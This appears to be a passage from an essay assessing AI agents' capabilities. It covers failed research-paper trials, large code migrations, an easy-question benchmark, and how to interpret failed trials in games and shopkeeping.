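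Kirgis and colleagues tried telling the agents to explore for longer, letting them use fresh subagents that had not seen the failed attempts, and asking the stronger model Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. None of these remedies fixed the main problems. They also repeated one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, and most of the same faults appeared. That agent had the opposite problem with money and spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. Because the faults persisted, a defect in one scaffold is unlikely to explain them.

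The study is small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some leading members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, so the result matched their expectations. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. But bias alone is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected the papers.

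AI models show some signs of creativity in simpler settings. In *Import AI 469*, Clark (2026) describes DiG-bench, a set of 70 games in which the player must discover both the rules and the objective. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the results show that the company's Fable model has some creative intuition. But each game's objective is already set, while a researcher may have to choose an objective and then abandon it if it proves unproductive.

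### Large programs and easy questions

AI agents can now do much longer projects when the goal is clear. Jarred Sumner reported in July 2026 that he had used Claude to move Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervised the work. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. According to Engineer's Codex, the engineer who did most of the work estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two.

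Rewriting a program is a long task, but it requires few decisions about what to build. The old program defines what the new one should do, and developers can run the same tests on both. The agent working on tables had only six days' work, but nobody could give it a test of whether its paper was good. The length of the work doesn't easily explain the difference in results, which fits the pattern that AI does best when it can check its own progress.

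AI still makes mistakes on some very simple questions, so a clear goal isn't the whole explanation. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every close variant of a question, the average fell to 86%. The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so AI probably makes fewer mistakes on everyday questions.

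Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This agrees with Khoja and Hiscott's view that poor vision, rather than poor reasoning, holds models back on visual puzzles. It also shows why models can score well on benchmarks and still disappoint as agents, since an agent that misreads one screen in fifty may never finish a job that involves reading hundreds.

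### Why failed trials are hard to interpret

A failed trial shows that a particular model, in a particular scaffold, could not do a task at the time. The cause could be a missing idea, but it could also be poor memory settings, too little training on similar work, or testing a few months before a capable model was available. Several recent failures had one of these more ordinary causes.

In April 2026, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* cited the children's game Pokémon as something frontier models couldn't beat, although it was much easier than most office jobs. By July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Chen's *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (2026) reports that within months, models went from barely beating that strategy game to winning more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting. They won at most 20% of the time at the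 hardest setting, so the game is still a useful test.

Trials are most informative when researchers change one thing at a time. On ARC-AGI-3, the same model did far better with improved memory, so its earlier failure was not evidence of a missing idea. When a new model succeeds in an old scaffold, as in Earthborne Rangers, the cause is less certain because the developer may have used a new training method. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a success came from known techniques or that fixing a failure requires unknown ones.

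Failures deserve more weight when they remain after several sensible attempts to fix them. Poor judgement in open-ended research is the strongest case among these trials, because it persisted across two developers' models, different scaffolds and direct instructions to behave differently. Learning from notes, exploring unfamiliar games and completing long, well-specified software projects all improved with methods that look like refinement or integration. The evidence from shopkeeping is mixed, because checklists helped in Anthropic's office, but an AI manager in San Francisco was still missing rent payments the following year.

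Even the research failures don't establish that AI needs a breakthrough. Developers have trained models intensively on mathematics and code, but have had much less opportunity to train them on week-long research projects, which are slow to run and hard to grade. If agents still abandon good ideas after a few hours once models have been trained on thousands of such projects, the case that AI needs a breakthrough will be considerably stronger.
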